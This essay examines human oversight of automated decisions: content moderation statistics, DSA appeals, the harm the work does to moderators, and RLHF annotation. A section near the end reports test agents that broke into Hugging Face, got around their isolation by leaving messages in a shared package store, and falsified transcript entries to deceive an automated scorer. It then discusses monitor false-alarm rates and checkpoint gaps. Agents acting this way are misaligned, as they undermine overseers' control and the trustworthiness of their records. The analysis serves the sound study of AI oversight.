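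The company's employees rated the usefulness of the exercise at 4.8 out of 5, and the company used a report on the results when developing its AI assistant. The employees raised some risks that a technical check might miss, such as colleagues talking to one another less. But the researchers collected opinions and themes, and did not test whether participants became better at catching a machine's mistakes. The exercises also could not have given a caseworker the hospital letter or more time to read it. They may be more useful to the people who decide how an office will use a machine than to those who review its decisions one by one.

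Organisations can also look for failures that individuals miss. Schlicker and colleagues recommend the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues described, in which someone monitors an AI system's results across many patients. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) proposes that organisations also insert known errors into the work, measure how many of them reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must hand the decision to a person. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The fakes may also help screeners stay alert, because screeners see apparent threats more often.

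If the benefits office tested caseworkers only with planted errors, the results would be misleading, because a caseworker who overturned every refusal would get a perfect score. The office would also have to plant refusals it knew were correct and count how many she overturned.

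## Human moderators and the monitoring of AI at scale

A social media company could not pay people to read every post, as the benefits office could for every refusal. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months. Content moderation, which means deciding which posts to remove, restrict or leave alone, therefore depends mainly on software, and human moderators review only a small part of the total. Companies that run AI agents now face a similar problem, because agents can produce far more text than their developers can read.

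### One post about a Pride march

Suppose a woman on Facebook posts a photograph of herself and four friends at a Pride march, with the caption "Proud dykes, twenty years on". "Dyke" is an insult for lesbians that many lesbians now use for themselves. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes roughly the process her post would go through.

Software first compares the post with a list of links, texts, images and videos that the company has already found to break its rules. The photograph is new, so there is no match. A classifier, a machine-learning system that sorts things into categories, then estimates how likely the post is to break each rule. It might give this post a score of 0.82 for hateful conduct, mostly because of one word.

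The company has to decide how high a score must be before the software removes a post by itself. If the score p is an accurate probability, the software should remove the post when

p > W / (W + L)

Here W is the harm of removing an innocent post and L is the harm of leaving an abusive one up. If the company thinks a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 0.9, and the software leaves the Pride post for a person to judge. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the software removes the post without anyone at the company seeing it. Whoever sets the threshold is making a moral judgement that will apply to thousands of future posts.

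The company could use a second, lower threshold to decide which posts go to moderators, and it would have to set that threshold partly by how many moderators it employs. Meta's software ranks posts for review by their severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. A caption that 40 people have seen may wait a long time behind a viral video of a threat.

When a moderator opens the post, a tool may highlight the slur. She can see from the photograph and the rest of the caption that the writer is describing herself, and Meta's policy allows slurs in that case if the intention is clear. The moderator should therefore leave the post up. If she removes it, the writer can ask for another review. If that fails, the writer may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its decisions.

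### How far moderators work by rule

In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic insults for effeminate men and explained that it wanted to reclaim them. According to the Oversight Board, five moderators fluent in Arabic reviewed the post. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it on appeal, the fourth removed it after another user complained, and the fifth upheld the removal. Meta eventually accepted that removing the post was a mistake, and in 2022 the Board agreed.

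The moderators had the same post and the same written exception for reclaimed slurs, but they disagreed about whether the exception applied. A moderator needs judgement to recognise a case of it, as with the benefits office's rule about "good cause". The same is true of TikTok's rule on harassment. According to an entry for one removal in May 2026 in the DSA Transparency Database's *Statement of reason details* (2026), the rule forbids answering harassment with harassment but excludes "non-harassing counterspeech". Nobody could apply that exclusion without already being able to tell harassment from a sharp reply.

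Corrêa and Mönig (2024) observe in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* that ethics has no easy yes-or-no answers and that most dilemmas depend heavily on context. A moderator still has to choose between a few buttons, and she is not free to follow her own moral views. Meta audits random samples of decisions by its moderators and algorithms, and compares them with the results it expects from its policies. A moderator who ignored a rule because she thought it was unjust would score badly. Moderators interpret the posts, but the people who write the policy decide what matters morally.

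Human moderators mostly work for the platforms. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforced the platforms' own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

### How much platforms automate and how often they are wrong

In the same six months, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items of ordinary user content in the EU, and software made 81% of those removals. The share varied greatly with the rule. The percentages in this table follow from the counts in Meta's report:

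| Reason for removal | Share removed automatically | Share of complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99.4% | 27.2% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 93.6% | 55.1% |
| Hateful conduct | 49.1% | 11.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| Violence and incitement | 11.1% | 16.2% |

Facebook relied mainly on people to moderate bullying and threats, where a joke between friends and a real threat may use the same words. Complaints about those removals succeeded less often than complaints about removals for nudity. People might have made fewer mistakes than the software, reviewers might be reluctant to overrule other people, or bullies might complain more readily than people whose photographs are removed for nudity.

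Nearly 35% of complaints about these removals succeeded, but the restored items amounted to only 3.3% of the number removed. Most people never complain, so the true error rate may be much higher. Meta estimated that about one in ten of its removals worldwide was wrong in the third quarter of 2025. If that rate also applied to Facebook's removals in the EU, about 2.4 million were wrong, three times as many as the company restored.

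Error rates may also vary by language. Facebook later reversed 10.7% of its automatic removals of content in English, 23.1% in Italian, 24.7% in Maltese and 5.9% in Slovenian. A low figure could mean that the software is accurate in that language or that its speakers rarely appeal. Few companies employ many people who could check which explanation is right. Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had 1,498 moderators for English, six for Estonian and none assigned to Maltese or Irish.

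### Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision about their content or account. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The first decision can be fully automatic, so the woman at the Pride march has a right to some human involvement only if she complains after her post is removed.

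It is less clear how much human involvement the article requires. The article could mean that someone reads every complaint, or that an employee supervises software that decides thousands of them. The word "solely" raises the same problem in Article 22 of the GDPR, where a person's signature on a machine's recommendation may not be enough human involvement. Meta reports that it takes a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from people whose posts or accounts it has restricted on Facebook and Instagram, which is fast but compatible with either reading.

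Human moderators could read every complaint Facebook receives about removed content and closed accounts. In six months, it received about 2.25 million complaints about removed content and 3.8 million about closed accounts. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 202,000 hours, or nearly 200 people working full time for those six months. Some complaints would take much longer, but a company of Meta's size could afford several times that number of people.

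Since the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply, users have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the European Commission says platforms reversed 30% of them. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

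Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) of a large number of default decisions, in which it rules for the user because the platform has not sent it the content. These rulings do not show that the platform misjudged a post, because nobody at the dispute body could see the post and weigh its context.

### Replacing moderators with AI

TikTok (2024) described its strategy as using "people for context and technology for scale". Its software then removed 80% of the videos that broke its rules, up from 62% a year earlier. By the first half of 2026, software made 94.1% of about 104 million removals in the EU, according to Social Media Today (2026). Over roughly the same period, the number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell 41%, from 6,354 to 3,738, although the company had added 64 in the latest six months. In 2025, TikTok moderators in Berlin went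 on strike over a plan to replace their team with AI and outside contractors.

The DSA does not prevent such cuts. Virkkunen (2025) confirmed in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the law does not specify what resources platforms must devote to moderation, as long as they enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately.

Most evidence about the quality of moderation comes from the companies. TikTok claimed that its automated moderation was 99.1% accurate in the second half of 2024, Social Media Today reported. A year later, according to the same outlet, the company said it had confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions as correct. If TikTok measured both figures the same way, which is uncertain, the error rate rose from 0.9% to 2.4%. At the higher rate, about 2.3 million of the automatic removals in early 2026 would have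 been wrong. Neither figure covers abusive videos that the software left up.

Meta plans to rely more on large language models over the next few years and to keep human reviewers for the most sensitive and difficult areas. It reports that in one test such models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than both its existing software and its human reviewers. But whether an account belongs to a celebrity is a question of fact, so this result is weak evidence that a model can recognise a reclaimed slur.

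By March 2026, Meta had begun to deploy the new systems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company also uses AI to measure how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms. If similar models remove posts and count the ones that are left, both may miss the same kinds of abuse, which would make the figures look better than they should. The report also mentions a bug that more than doubled wrongful removals for a short time in late 2025.

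The study *Trading nuance for scale?* found that automated moderation in the EU was associated with faster and more uniform enforcement, while manual moderation was associated with longer delays and decisions that more often applied only in certain countries. This is a correlation, and platforms may assign human moderators the cases that raise questions of national law. Uniformity is also a mixed benefit, since a classifier that removed every post containing "dyke" would do so whether or not the word was used as a slur.

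### What the work costs moderators

Moderators spend their days looking at material most people would close at once. Selena Scola, who reviewed content for Facebook in California, sued the company in 2018, saying the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020, without admitting wrongdoing, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle the case, which covered more than 10,000 American moderators.

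In Kenya, more than 180 moderators sued Meta and a contractor, Sama, in 2023. Over 140 of them were diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to medical reports filed in the case. The proportion among moderators in general may well be lower, because these moderators had chosen to sue and the reports were part of their case. Ruth Spence and colleagues found broader evidence in a 2024 survey. Moderators who were exposed to distressing content more often had higher levels of self-reported psychological distress, and this link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues. A survey taken at a single time cannot prove that the content caused the distress, but that is by far the most likely explanation.

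Many moderators also earn little. The Verge reported in 2019 that a Facebook contractor in Arizona paid its moderators $28,800 a year, and TIME reported in 2022 that some of Sama's moderators in Nairobi took home about $1.50 an hour. Meta says its contracts now require suppliers to provide good pay, counselling and a 24-hour support line.

The harm to moderators is a serious moral argument for automation, even if machines judge no better than people. Once a moderator has identified a video of child abuse, matching software can remove exact copies without anyone else having to watch it. In the first half of 2025, software made 77% of Facebook's EU removals for child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. The remaining removals, about 87,000, were not fully automatic. If a classifier could handle most of those with only slightly more mistakes than people make, using it to spare the moderators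 would probably be justified.

The argument is much weaker for the Pride post, since reading it would not traumatise anyone. Automation may also make the remaining jobs worse. If software took the easy cases, a moderator who used to see a beheading among dozens of harmless complaints might see little except violence. The strikers in Berlin wanted to keep their jobs. Shorter shifts, better pay and tools that blur images or remove their colour would reduce the harm without putting anyone out of work.

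### The people behind automated verdicts

Software that removes a post without review still relies on the judgement of earlier moderators. When Facebook's moderators find a violation, they label it with the rule it breaks, and Meta uses the labels to train its classifiers. Suppose moderators reviewed thousands of posts like the one with the Arabic insults and split three to two in favour of removal, as the five reviews did. A classifier trained on their labels would tend to give the next such post a score of about 0.6. That score would come from disagreement among the moderators, most of whom had misapplied the rule, though it would look like the classifier's own uncertainty.

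Before Meta launches a new classifier, it runs the system without letting it act, and human reviewers check what it would have done. People therefore supply both the examples the classifier learns from and the standard Meta judges it by. Changes to reviewer training can also alter the official statistics. Meta attributes an apparent increase in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to such changes, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

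Chatbots also learn from people's ratings. An annotator, whom a developer pays to label or rate data, might see two replies to a user who asks whether to report her sister for benefit fraud, and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to score the preferred kind of reply higher. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score well. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described this method in 2022. They used about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. The resulting model's moral verdicts depended partly on the contractors' preferences and on the instructions OpenAI gave them.

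Developers can replace many annotators with a model that rates replies against written principles, as Anthropic has done. People still write the principles, and the model that applies them learned from human writing what words like "harmful" mean.

Some annotators' work closely resembles content moderation. TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers for Sama had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, which wanted a filter that could detect such text. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

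Other reviewers read chatbot conversations after they take place. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its software detects a user who seems to be planning to harm someone, it passes the conversation to a small team. The team can ban the user, and if it believes there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. A reviewer may have to decide whether a man who asks about poisons is planning a murder or writing a thriller. A wrong decision could lead to a death or send the police to a novelist's home. Some users will also object to a stranger reading what they thought was private, even if the reviewers make fewer mistakes.

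### Reading what AI agents write

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of AI, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

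The researchers identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files. A person who read them all might need:

- 525 hours for the messages, at 30 seconds each
- 1,000 hours for the files, at 10 minutes each
- 1,525 hours in total, or 38 working weeks of 40 hours.

The agents wrote most of the message board posts in about five days, so 13 people reading around the clock could have kept up. OpenAI could easily have paid for that if it had known that the board existed and that the readers would understand strings of abbreviations about software flaws. The transcripts of what the agents thought and did were far longer. The researchers had about 1,300 of them, many of which were millions of tokens (words or fragments of words) long. If the transcripts averaged 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need over 60 years of full-time work to read them all.

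The researchers had six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. The researchers believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that no group of people could have done the work in six days.

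The records were not entirely reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, agents falsified some entries, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases the researchers found were small tests. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to deceive an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check their transcripts for cheating. An overseer who relies on software to read such records has to allow for agents tailoring their entries to that software.

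### Monitors, checkpoints and Singapore's framework

The usual response to this volume is to have software watch the agents and ask people only about the steps that matter most. Singapore published a framework of this kind on 22 January 2026, under which people remain accountable for what the agents do. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement, presents it as guidance for organisations that use agents. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026) lists its four parts: limit each agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, require human approval at certain checkpoints, test and restrict the system by technical means, and make users responsible too.

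An opinion piece in the Norwegian technology publication Digi.no praises the framework for involving people only at critical and irreversible steps, while "watchdog agents" monitor the rest and raise the alarm. The piece argues that constant human approval gives false security. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework lists automation bias among the risks, so it does not treat its own checkpoints as immune to this problem.

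Suppose the benefits office replaces its machine with an agent. The agent can look up filing dates, ask claimants for documents and draft letters by itself, but a caseworker must approve every refusal before it goes out. A monitor alerts a supervisor if the agent does something unusual, such as opening the file of someone who has not made a claim.

Even a good monitor would raise many false alarms. If the agent takes a million steps a month and 100 of them are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. A supervisor would have to dismiss more than a hundred false alerts for each real one, and people stop paying attention when they do this kind of work. The office could make the monitor less sensitive, but then it would miss more harmful steps.

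Checkpoints have a different weakness, because a harmful course of action may begin with a step nobody would think to check. The agent might decide not to ask the mother why she filed late. That decision looks trivial and is easy to reverse, but it means the caseworker who approves the refusal never sees a hospital letter. At OpenAI, the main message board began when one agent found that it could create a folder in the package store and gave the folder a name other agents could read.

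People had also reviewed the system to some extent after heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests, replaced the package store with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next evening, agents were leaving each other messages again.

Under a framework like Singapore's, people at the benefits office would still decide which files and tools the agent can use, which steps need approval, how many false alarms to accept and when to shut the agent down. Caseworkers would decide whether to send each refusal. No person would decide most of what happens to a claim before then, including what the agent asks the claimant. If the agent never asked the mother about the hospital, the managers who set its instructions and limits should answer for that.
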